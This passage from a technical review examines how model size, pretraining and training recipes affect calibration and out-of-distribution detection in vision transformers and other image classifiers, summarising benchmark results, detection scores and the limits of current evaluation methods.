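Calibration showed no steady trend with model size. Small had the best calibration on one of the three datasets for diabetic eye disease. Of the two glaucoma datasets, Base had the best calibration on one and Large on the other. When the models predicted from an eye scan whether a patient would have a stroke within three years, ECE was 0.125 for Small, 0.024 for Base and 0.312 for Large.

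Such large jumps probably reflect the training procedure more than model size. Hou and colleagues trained each model for 100 passes over the data and kept the version with the highest AUROC on validation images. AUROC does not measure calibration, so a very overconfident version could be selected as easily as a well-calibrated one. They also did not use temperature scaling, which might have brought the three models much closer in calibration.

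Some of the datasets are tiny. One, covering several eye diseases, has 601 images in total, and Hou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.013 for Small on it. If ECE used only the top class, even a perfectly calibrated model would normally have a higher value by chance with so few images. They may have included the probabilities of every class, which would make the value hard to compare with most other ECE values.

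At the same model size, the pretraining that gave better calibration depended on the task. RETFound, a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs and 1.6 million retinal images, has 303 million parameters, the same as DINOv2 Large. DINOv2 Large had the lower ECE on one glaucoma dataset (0.040 against 0.065), while RETFound had the lower ECE for stroke (0.212 against 0.312). RETFound was also generally better calibrated than the DINOv2 models for heart failure and heart attacks.

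### Satellite networks

The satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues contains three pairs of models that differ mainly in size. The pretrained networks stayed frozen, so differences in how fine-tuning changes the features can't affect the comparison. The ResNets and ViTs learned from labelled photographs, while OLMoEarth learned from satellite images by predicting hidden content. The table gives averages over four datasets, with corrupted images at severity level three of five.

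| Frozen network | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | ECE, cloud | ECE, sensor noise | ECE, motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.0% | 0.039 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 0.030 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5% | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.0% | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| OLMoEarth Tiny | 77.5% | 0.026 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| OLMoEarth Base | 83.7% | 0.044 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

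The larger model is more accurate on clean images in all three pairs. Under cloud and noise, the larger ResNet and ViT are better calibrated than the smaller ones, but the larger OLMoEarth model is worse calibrated. These differences are fairly consistent across severities. At every severity of cloud, ViT-L/16 has lower ECE than ViT-B/16, and OLMoEarth Base has higher ECE than Tiny. The same is true for noise, except at the highest severity for the ViTs and the lowest for OLMoEarth.

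Only one pair was pretrained on satellite images, so the reversal could be specific to OLMoEarth. It is still evidence against the idea that a larger pretrained model will be better calibrated whenever it is more accurate. Lehmann and colleagues did not analyse these pairs, and they list parameter count among the differences that complicate their comparison of satellite and general-purpose networks.

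Their analysis of the features suggests one way pretraining could affect overconfidence. They measured how similar each network's features were for clean and corrupted images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.82 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on photographs. If a network's features barely change when cloud covers the scene, the output layer receives nearly the same input and is likely to stay confident, even when the useful information is gone. OLMoEarth Base was among the most extreme cases, with similarity above 0.8 even at the highest severities of cloud and motion blur. But Panopticon, another satellite network, also had stable features and was the least overconfident by their measure of confident errors, so stable features do not always lead to overconfidence.

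## Detecting unknown classes with larger vision transformers

In 2021, vision transformers greatly improved the detection of images from classes outside a model's class list. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, then tested how well it separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. It reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier method.

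### Similar classes as the harder test

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photograph, and many of their classes are similar. CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks. A network that can recognise buses has learned features that also appear in photographs of vans, so it represents a van close to a known class. Street-view house numbers are much easier to detect as unknown, and several older methods already had an AUROC near 0.99 on that test.

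The table gives results with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. All five models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The last is a hybrid that puts a ResNet-50 in front of the transformer.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |
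| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B/16 | 91.7% | 0.962 | 0.921 |

Accuracy doesn't explain the ViT's lead, because the larger BiT model is slightly more accurate but much worse at detecting unknown classes. MLP-Mixer nearly matches the ViT. Both models' strong detection could be due to their lack of convolutions or their shared training recipe, and the same is true of their good calibration in the 2021 comparison.

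Fort and colleagues tested only Base ViTs, so their only evidence about size comes from BiT. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the larger BiT model had the higher AUROC under both scores. When they swapped the datasets, the larger model had a slightly lower AUROC under both scores (0.946 against 0.955 with Mahalanobis distance), and its accuracy was no higher. The Plex study compared ViT sizes on the same pair of datasets and found that AUROC rose from Small to Base to Large.

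A perfect score on this test is probably impossible. Some of the CIFAR-10 images that the hybrid mistook for known ones had wrong labels, such as a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Others were vans that could pass for buses. The researchers also tried the task themselves, picking out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of the two datasets. They had an AUROC of 0.96 over 3,780 images, about the same as the hybrid.

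### Pretraining without fine-tuning

In 2021, Fort and colleagues found that pretraining alone was not enough for good detection. In a plot of a pretrained ViT's features, CIFAR-100 classes already formed distinct clusters, but the Mahalanobis scores of known and unknown images were not well separated. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, images of automobiles, an unknown class, were much farther from the known classes.

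A related experiment compared the hybrid's pretrained and fine-tuned features when the detector received some labelled examples of the unknown classes. A new output layer was trained to recognise both the 100 known classes and the ten unknown ones, and the detection score was the total probability of the known classes. With one example per unknown class, the hybrid's AUROC was 0.887 on its pretrained features and 0.987 on its fine-tuned ones. With 100 examples per class, the gap was smaller, at 0.977 and 0.997 respectively.

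The kind of pretraining also mattered. A ViT-B/16 pretrained without labels by a method called DINO had an AUROC of 0.888 after fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues compared it with a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels, which reached 0.931. They stopped fine-tuning the label-pretrained model early so that the two had nearly equal accuracy.

### Two audits of public ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 public classifiers on unknown classes in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. ViT-L/32 at 384 pixels ranked first at every level of difficulty. Their companion paper, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), tests 523 classifiers on known classes only. Its AUROC is the same metric as the Plex study's calibration AUROC, which compares right answers with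 wrong ones.

The benchmark draws its unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, leaving out the 1,000 ImageNet classes and any that overlap with them. It excludes "bear", for instance, because ImageNet includes brown bears, and "pool table" because pictures of pool balls usually show one. Each remaining class $c$ contributes 200 images. The model's average confidence on 150 of them measures how hard the class is for that model:

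$$s(c) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in c} \mathrm{conf}(x)$$

The classes are then sorted by $s(c)$, and a window of 1,000 consecutive classes is placed at eleven positions along the list, from easiest to hardest, to give difficulty levels 0 to 10. The other 50 images of each class are used for testing. At level 10, even the best models performed close to chance. One of the hardest classes is the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, an ImageNet class. Every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

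This procedure tests each model on its own set of classes, which complicates comparisons. Models can still be compared at level 10, because if model A does better on its hardest classes than model B does on B's hardest classes, A would also do better than B on B's hardest classes, since no set is harder for A than its own. The same argument works in reverse at level 0, but neither argument applies to the levels in between.

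### How well size and accuracy predict detection

Galil and colleagues used a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings agree exactly, to measure how closely detection followed model size. The correlation between AUROC and parameter count was only 0.45 across all models, but it was 0.91 among ViTs and 0.94 among Swin transformers. In a few families, the larger models were worse. These figures are for level 5, one of the levels where the models' tests are not strictly comparable, but they are still the broadest evidence that larger ViTs detect unknown classes better.

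Accuracy predicted AUROC better than size did across all 525 models, with a correlation of 0.65 when AUROC was averaged over the levels. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the level. For these models, the best predictor was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on known classes (0.54 to 0.77). Someone choosing among highly accurate models would learn more from this separation than from small differences in accuracy.

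On clean images, by contrast, the relationship between model size and calibration changed direction with the training recipe. In the companion paper, Galil and colleagues split the ViTs into two groups by recipe. Among the 31 in the better-performing group, larger models separated right answers from wrong ones better (a correlation of 0.50) but were worse calibrated (−0.67, where a positive value would mean that ECE improved with size). Among the 26 ViTs trained with other recipes, the correlation for calibration was +0.41. These values are for models without temperature scaling, so differences in average confidence could explain some of the change.

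### What the training recipe changes

The group of ViTs that did best at detecting unknown classes also did best on known ones. The training recipes differ in many settings, and the table shows three of them. CutMix pastes part of one training image onto another and blends their labels in proportion to the area each image covers. SAM is an optimizer that looks for weights where the loss stays low under small changes to the weights.

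| Recipe | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | Batch size | CutMix | In the best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | yes | 4,096 | no | yes |
| ViT with tuned augmentation | yes | 4,096 | no | yes |
| ViT with SAM | no | 4,096 | no | yes |
| DeiT | no | 1,024 | yes | no |
| DeiT3 | no | 2,048 | yes | no |
| DeiT3, pretrained | yes | 2,048 | yes | no |
| torchvision | no | 512 | yes | no |

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the SAM models performed well without it and the pretrained DeiT3 models gained little from it. Batch size remained a possible cause, but Galil and colleagues doubted that doubling it could matter so much. They ruled out heavy augmentation because the best training recipes used little of it.

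Heavy augmentation could still have caused the weaker results. All four of the less successful recipes used CutMix, and none of the three best did. CutMix's blended labels teach a model to be less than certain about known images, which could narrow the confidence gap between known and unknown ones. Testing this would require training the same ViT with and without CutMix.

Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, helped more consistently. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed in only one part of their training. Distillation improved detection most at levels above 3, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at levels 0 to 3. Distillation also improved calibration on known classes. In XCiT, another transformer family, larger models were worse than smaller ones at separating right answers from wrong ones without distillation (a correlation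 of −0.79), but somewhat better with it (0.35).

The training recipe could also matter more than model size. The Large model from the Plex study had an AUROC of 0.877 for separating right answers from wrong ones on ImageNet. Galil and colleagues found 18 ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k that scored higher, including two small models with 22 and 36 million parameters.

### Choosing a score for a vision transformer

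Galil and colleagues found that most of the 525 classifiers detected unknown classes less well when the largest logit replaced maximum softmax probability as the score. ViTs were an exception. ViT-L/32 improved by 10.6%, and its pairing with the largest logit was the best combination of model and score in the study. The plain Large model in the Plex study also improved on Places365 when the largest logit was used.

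Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *ViM* that the softmax discards the overall size of the logits, so an image that weakly resembles a class and one that strongly resembles it can get the same confidence. They also explain that the logits exclude any part of the feature vector that the output layer ignores.

How much information the output layer discards depends on the model's size and the number of classes. A ViT-B has 768 features. On CIFAR-100, its output layer reduces them to 100 logits, so at least 668 independent directions in the feature space don't affect the logits. This may be why Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the features, did so well in the CIFAR test. On ImageNet, a ViT-B has 1,000 logits, more than its number of features, so the output layer may lose nothing, although taking only the largest logit still discards most of the information. ViT-22B has 6,144 features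 for the same 1,000 classes, so at least 5,144 directions don't affect the logits. Scores based on features could therefore matter more for the largest models, but the published tests of ViT-22B used only maximum softmax probability.

Wang and colleagues combined both kinds of information. They found the directions in which the features of known images vary most, and measured the length $r(x)$ of the part of an image's features that lies outside them. They then treated this length as the logit of an extra, "unknown" class, whose softmax probability is the score:

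$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, r(x))}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_k) + \exp(\alpha\, r(x))}$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts $r(x)$ on the same scale as the ordinary logits. On a BiT model, the method achieved an average AUROC of 0.909 over four sets of unknown images, compared with 0.866 for the best existing score.

Temperature scaling can also affect detection, because it can change how images rank by confidence even though it never changes the order of the classes for any one image. Suppose one image has two plausible classes with logits of 5 and 3, and its other classes contribute negligibly, while another image has one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.75. With a temperature of 0.5, they become 0.982 and 0.9999, so the second image now ranks higher. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), temperature scaling raised a ResNet-50's AUROC on similar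 unknown classes from 0.760 to 0.771.

In OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage on ImageNet for ViT-B/16 or a small Swin transformer over ResNet-50, even though both transformers were about five points more accurate. The two best methods for ResNet-50, ReAct and ASH, change the network's internal activations before computing the logits, and both did much worse on the transformers. Relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better on transformers than on ResNets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most methods were designed around convolutional networks. The training recipe may also be a reason, since their ViT came from torchvision, whose ViTs were not in Galil and colleagues' best group.

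### Known classes in damaged images

Most detection tests use clean images of the known classes. Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call full-spectrum detection, in which shifted images of known classes count as known. For example, if dogs are a known class, a detector makes a mistake when it rejects a blurred photo of a dog as unknown.

It is easy to confuse blurred images of known classes with images of unknown classes, because blur lowers a model's confidence and low confidence is also the usual sign of an unknown class. Maximum softmax probability can't distinguish an image that might show any of several known classes from one that shows none of them. Good calibration doesn't solve this. If a model classifies only 40% of badly blurred images correctly, its average confidence on them should be 0.4, and it could easily give an unknown animal a higher confidence than that.

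The full-spectrum test on ImageNet adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2 to the 45,000 clean images. The unknown images stay the same. For most methods, AUROC on similar unknown classes fell by more than 10%. For ResNet-50 with maximum softmax probability, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

That average hides a worse result for the shifted images. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so it splits according to how many known images are clean:

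$$0.608 = \tfrac{45}{95}\times 0.760 + \tfrac{50}{95}\times \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{shifted}}$$

This gives 0.47 for the shifted images, slightly worse than guessing. More often than not, a ResNet-50 was more confident on an image of an unknown class than on a cartoon, corrupted or newly collected image of a known class.

Little is known about how this drop changes with ViT size. Zhang and colleagues compared three ViT-Base models that differ in pretraining but not in size: one trained on ImageNet, CLIP without fine-tuning, and DINOv2 with a new output layer. DINOv2 did better than the ImageNet model in every test, with and without shifted images. CLIP did better than it on the easier unknown classes, but not consistently on those similar to the known classes.

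The drop may be smaller for larger models, though the evidence is indirect. Accuracy and ECE on ImageNet-C imply an average confidence close to 0.84 for ViT-22B and between about 0.65 and 0.75 for ViT-L/32, so the larger model was more confident on corrupted images of known classes. Whether this helps detection depends on the larger model's confidence on unknown classes in the same test, and the ViT-22B paper did not test unknown classes and corrupted images together.

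Zhang and colleagues argue that labelling damaged images of familiar classes as unknown takes away the classifier's chance to answer correctly, and that people don't confuse a damaged picture with a new kind of object. However, a hospital might prefer to send a badly blurred scan to a doctor even if it shows a familiar disease. A system could use separate scores for unfamiliar classes and for answers that are likely to be wrong.

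### Known objects in the unknown-class sets

Some images in the unknown-class sets show known classes. Wang and colleagues found that many images in widely used selections from the scene datasets Places and SUN were indistinguishable from images of ImageNet classes. A texture dataset has a "bubbly" category, although "bubble" is an ImageNet class. This happened because researchers had chosen images by their labels without checking each one. For the CIFAR tests in OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 overlapping images from Places365 and 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

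Contamination can penalise a better model. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the supposedly unknown images contain known objects, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,A + \varepsilon\,A'$$

where $A$ is the AUROC on the truly unknown images and $A'$ is the AUROC on the contaminated ones. A model that recognises the known objects as confidently as it does in ordinary images has an $A'$ of about 0.5. Suppose that a fifth of the images are contaminated. A small model with an $A$ of 0.85 misses some of the known objects and has an $A'$ of 0.65, so its measured AUROC is 0.81. A large model with an $A$ of 0.92 spots them all, and its measured AUROC is 0.836. The true gain of 0.07 has shrunk to less than 0.03. Contamination may have hidden some of ViT-22B's improvement on Places365 in this way.

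*In or Out?* (2023) introduced a cleaner test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images checked by hand, and reports results for each unknown class separately. OpenOOD uses NINCO as one of its two test sets of unknown classes similar to ImageNet's. Wang and colleagues built a larger hand-checked set, OpenImage-O, with 17,632 images chosen without a list of categories.

ImageNet-O has a different bias, against ResNet-50, because all of its images fooled that model. Galil and colleagues found that every other model they tested did better on it than ResNet-50 did. Comparing a large ViT with ResNet-50 on this set would exaggerate the benefit of the ViT.

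### Unknown classes that appeared in pretraining

Overlap with the pretraining data can make detection look easier than it would be for classes the model has never seen. The unknown classes in Galil and colleagues' benchmark come from ImageNet-21k, and many of the top-ranked ViTs learned to recognise those classes in pretraining. SSB-hard, the other set of similar classes in OpenOOD, consists of 980 ImageNet-21k categories. The CIFAR test is affected too, since ImageNet-21k includes dogs, ships and trucks.

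Pretraining can give a model a lot of information about classes outside the set it is asked to recognize. Fort and colleagues tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 without fine-tuning. Using only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, it detected CIFAR-10 images as unknown with an AUROC of 0.695. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as alternatives, without any example images, raised the AUROC to 0.947.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) avoids the overlap by testing models trained only on ImageNet. It compares 56 ResNet-50s and four ViT-B/16s, averaging AUROC over 21 scores and eight sets of unknown images. The ViTs were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. Together with the OpenOOD results, this suggests that a ViT's advantage depends heavily on its pretraining or training recipe.

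Overlap can't fully explain Galil and colleagues' ranking. The SAM models were in the best group even though they weren't trained on ImageNet-21k, and the DeiT3 models pretrained on it were not in that group. Overlap alone also doesn't create a size trend among ViTs that share the same pretraining data. But larger models may retain more detail about the overlapping classes, so part of the 0.91 correlation could disappear on classes that none of the models were trained on.

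Whether the overlap matters depends on the use. If a shop fine-tunes a ViT to recognise its own products, the unknowns will mostly be other everyday objects, and pretraining on those objects helps. A biologist looking for undescribed species needs to know how the model handles things absent from all its training data. That is especially hard to test for models pretrained on JFT, because people outside Google can't check which classes the dataset contains.

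### Frozen models at three sizes

By 2026, good results on the CIFAR test no longer required fine-tuning. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used frozen features from *DINOv3* at three sizes and gave their detectors no class labels. The simpler detector computes an image's Mahalanobis distance to the average of all the known images' features instead of to the nearest class.

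The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features of known images. The diffusion model estimates a vector $s(z)$, which points in the direction where features like $z$ become more common, and ReSCOPED computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(z)}$$

For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)$ is $-z$, so the numerator is the squared length of $z$ and the denominator is $d$. A typical sample has a squared length close to $d$, so $T$ is close to 1. Real features don't follow a normal distribution, so the method learns which values of $T$ are usual for known images and treats other values as signs of an unknown image.

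| Frozen DINOv3 model | Parameters (millions) | ReSCOPED, average AUROC on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 | 0.983 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.986 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 0.992 |

This gain cut the chance of ranking a pair of images wrongly by about half, from 0.017 to 0.008. The difference between the two detectors also became negligible at the largest size. In the Plex study, by contrast, the choice of score still mattered a great deal for a Large ViT. One likely reason is that the two detectors both use the full feature vector, whereas maximum softmax probability uses only one number.

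On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 with the frozen DINOv3 ViT-L. This is slightly below the 0.955 that Fort and colleagues reached with a fine-tuned ViT-B/16, even though the ViT-L is more than three times as large.

All three models use the same patch size and training method, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than most. However, the smaller models learned from DINOv3's 6.7-billion-parameter model, which probably narrowed the differences between them. Barkley and colleagues also shrank the images in the small-dataset tests to 32 pixels before enlarging them, so that differences in resolution couldn't reveal which images belonged to unknown classes. The results may therefore not apply to detailed photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tests a longer series of models, up to DINOv2's ViT-G/14, but their training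 methods vary along with size.

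## Whether scale removes the errors of out-of-distribution detectors

Larger vision transformers usually have a higher AUROC for detecting unknown classes, but some errors may remain at any size. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that scale cannot fix detectors built on classifiers, because the usual scores measure the wrong thing. The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found substantial errors at every size tested, up to the largest DINOv2 model. Later work suggests that many of these errors come from the scores rather than the models' features.

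### What confidence and distance measure

Confidence measures how clearly one known class fits an image better than the others, so an image of an unknown class can easily receive high confidence. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to tell automobiles from trucks, then showed it photographs of dogs. It classified clearly recognisable dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as real trucks. Larger networks made similar errors. On photographs of striped textures, every confidence-based score that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet classifiers did about as well as guessing.

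Low confidence can be just as misleading. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of images from ImageNet-21k classes outside the usual 1,000. The AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 0.6.

Feature distance measures how unusual an image is in terms of the features a network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The features of dogs, an unknown class, almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

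An ideal detector would estimate the probability that an image shows an unknown class. Let $p_k(x)$ and $p_u(x)$ be the probability densities of known and unknown images, and let $\pi$ be the share of images that are unknown. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p_u(x)}{\pi\,p_u(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_k(x)}$$

This depends on the ratio of the two densities, and known images provide no information about $p_u$. Zhang and Wischik also argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is the principled score.

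Li and colleagues give an example with one feature, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for known images and around 2 for unknown ones. A detector that flags values far from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high values raises it to 0.921, but choosing that rule requires knowing that unknown images tend to have higher values.

### Two sources of error

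Li and colleagues measured how much of a detector's error comes from the features and how much from the score. They trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both known and unknown images, and tested it on held-out images of both kinds. If even the oracle confuses them, the model's features probably do not distinguish them well:

$$\text{error from indistinguishable features} = 1-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{oracle}}$$

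The other source of error is irrelevant features, directions in the feature space that do not help to separate known from unknown images. To measure it, Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, on known and unknown images together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC:

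$$\text{error from irrelevant features} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{selected}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{all}}$$

Irrelevant features hurt detection because Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction. Suppose that a ViT-B's 768 features vary independently, and that unknown images differ from known ones by four standard deviations in a single direction. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.995. With all 768 directions, the AUROC would fall to about 0.61, because random variation in the others obscures most of the difference. With 32 directions, including the useful one, it would be about 0.88.

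Selecting directions this way raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average across two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But the best directions depended on the unknown images. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only known images, and they gave the ViTs little or no improvement.

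### How the errors change with size

Li and colleagues ran this analysis on 12 models: three ResNets and nine ViTs with several kinds of pretraining. The largest, a DINOv2 model that they call ViT-G/14, has about 1.1 billion parameters, so it is closer in size to Google's ViT-g than to Google's ViT-G. For each model, they compared the oracle with the best of six scores, including maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, Mahalanobis distance and ViM.

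On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features fell very slowly as models grew, and was still above 0.05 for the largest model. The best score stayed well below the oracle throughout, and selecting directions with the oracle's help recovered much of the difference. Selected directions also clearly beat the best score on textures and iNaturalist. The paper plots these gaps but doesn't list their values.

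The table compares the FPR@95 of pairs of ViTs with the same kind of pretraining, using textures as the unknown images. FPR@95 is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones.

| Pretraining | Models | FPR@95, maximum softmax | FPR@95, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | S/16, then B/16 | 67.2%, then 58.6% | 57.9%, then 54.4% |
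| DINO | S/16, then B/16 | 61.2%, then 53.1% | 40.0%, then 35.1% |
| CLIP | B/16, then L/14 | 65.7%, then 54.3% | 53.0%, then 44.1% |
| DINOv2 | B/14, then G/14 | 53.5%, then 48.0% | 40.9%, then 34.4% |

The larger model did better in every pair, but the largest DINOv2 model still accepted about a third of the textures with the better score. On ImageNet-OOD, it accepted 56% of the unknown images when using maximum softmax probability and 45% when using the largest logit.

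A separate experiment covered 54 models from nine architecture families, including ViT, MLP-Mixer, ConvNeXt and ResNet, with six pretraining setups ranging from ImageNet alone to a billion Instagram images. It had no oracle and no DINOv2 models, and only compared ImageNet accuracy with the AUROC of maximum softmax probability. Among weaker models, AUROC rose with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied much more, and pretraining data had a larger effect. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the unknown images, had clearly higher AUROC than others with nearly the same accuracy.

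Because neither experiment isolates size, the slow fall in error can't be extrapolated to a model of 10 or 100 billion parameters.

### Whether the oracle is a fair bound

The oracle is a linear classifier, which can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, so its error may not be irreducible, although Li and colleagues describe it that way. For example, no flat boundary can isolate an unknown class that lies between several known ones in the feature space, but distance to the nearest known class might. The oracle also uses only the final features. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) reports that following an image's features through the layers improves detection, though the gain depends on the architecture and the shift. This suggests that the final features don't contain everything a detector could use.

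In other ways the oracle has an unfair advantage. It learns from examples of the same unknown dataset used in the test, so it could partly rely on differences in how the datasets were collected. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, warn that unknown images from an outside source can introduce such differences.

Wrong labels among the known images also add to the oracle's error, but probably not much. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They confirmed that 655 showed unknown classes and could not decide on 980 others. Even if all 1,635 were indistinguishable from unknown images, they would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by only 0.016 on the full validation set, about a third of the 0.05 that Li and colleagues measured for the largest model.

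A faulty benchmark can produce a much larger gap between a detector and a linear classifier trained with labels. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) identifies this problem in a test on scanned documents, which counted memos as unknown although the model had trained on them. Mahalanobis distance correctly rated the memos as familiar, so its AUROC was only 0.555, while the linear classifier separated them perfectly. After Balachandran removed memos from training, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937 and the linear classifier 0.985.

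This fault seems uncommon. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of known and unknown datasets, and only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 showed the warning sign, apparently because the test is hard rather than because of a leak. In 19 clean settings, the reader with labels had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it, so a gap remained there too. Those tests used signals from switching off parts of the network, so they support the general argument but don't measure the gap for large ViTs.

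### Better scores without unknown images

Some of the error in Mahalanobis distance can be removed using known images alone. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of feature vectors vary far more than the method assumes. In many models, images with short vectors appear close to the known classes whatever they show. Müller and Hein therefore divide each vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances:

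$$\hat f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unknown images, normalisation lowered FPR@95 by 7.6 percentage points on average. The table gives averages over the five sets before and after normalisation. All the models were fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Training | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT with tuned augmentation, ImageNet-21k | 36.7% → 31.7% | 25.7% → 28.3% | 21.0% → 23.9% | not tested |
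| DeiT3, ImageNet-21k | 50.2% → 42.4% | 39.8% → 32.5% | 34.9% → 30.1% | not tested |
| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 52.4% → 46.5% | 51.5% → 46.7% | 45.3% → 39.7% | not tested |
| CLIP | not tested | 43.2% → 28.1% | 28.2% → 22.4% | 27.1% → 22.0% |

Normalising the features of CLIP's Base model helped as much as switching to the Large one. After normalisation, moving from Large to Huge gained only 0.4 points. Normalisation made the Base and Large ViTs with tuned augmentation worse, probably because their feature lengths needed no correction. Li and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance without normalisation, so normalising the features might reduce the gap they found without needing any unknown images.

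Detection also depends on the features a model learns. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2's ViT-B beat earlier detectors without being fine-tuned, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet worsened detection on three of four datasets. This fits Li and colleagues' point that training on known classes does little to make a network keep features that would identify other classes. Fort and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2021 that fine-tuning greatly improved detection, but their ViT had different pretraining.

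Replacing the classifier with a generative model has had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which failed badly at detecting textures and often reconstructed them accurately although it had never trained on them. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) supports their criticism of classifiers, but in its tests only generative methods flagged unfamiliar brain recordings. The difference may come from the type of data or from how each study defined the task.

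Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how much a model's predictions would change with different training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the number of known images grows, even though unknown classes still exist. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts the objection and does not consider OOD detection a suitable test of its own uncertainty estimates.

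### Why AUROC can rise while many errors remain

Larger models are better at detecting difficult unknown classes. Barkley and colleagues tested frozen DINOv3 models, treating 200 ImageNet classes as known. Averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.707 for ViT-S, 0.797 for ViT-B and 0.887 for ViT-L. The gap between it and ReSCOPED, their diffusion-based detector, shrank from 0.093 to 0.005. Without an oracle, though, similar AUROCs don't show that either detector is near the best possible result, since both could be missing the same images.

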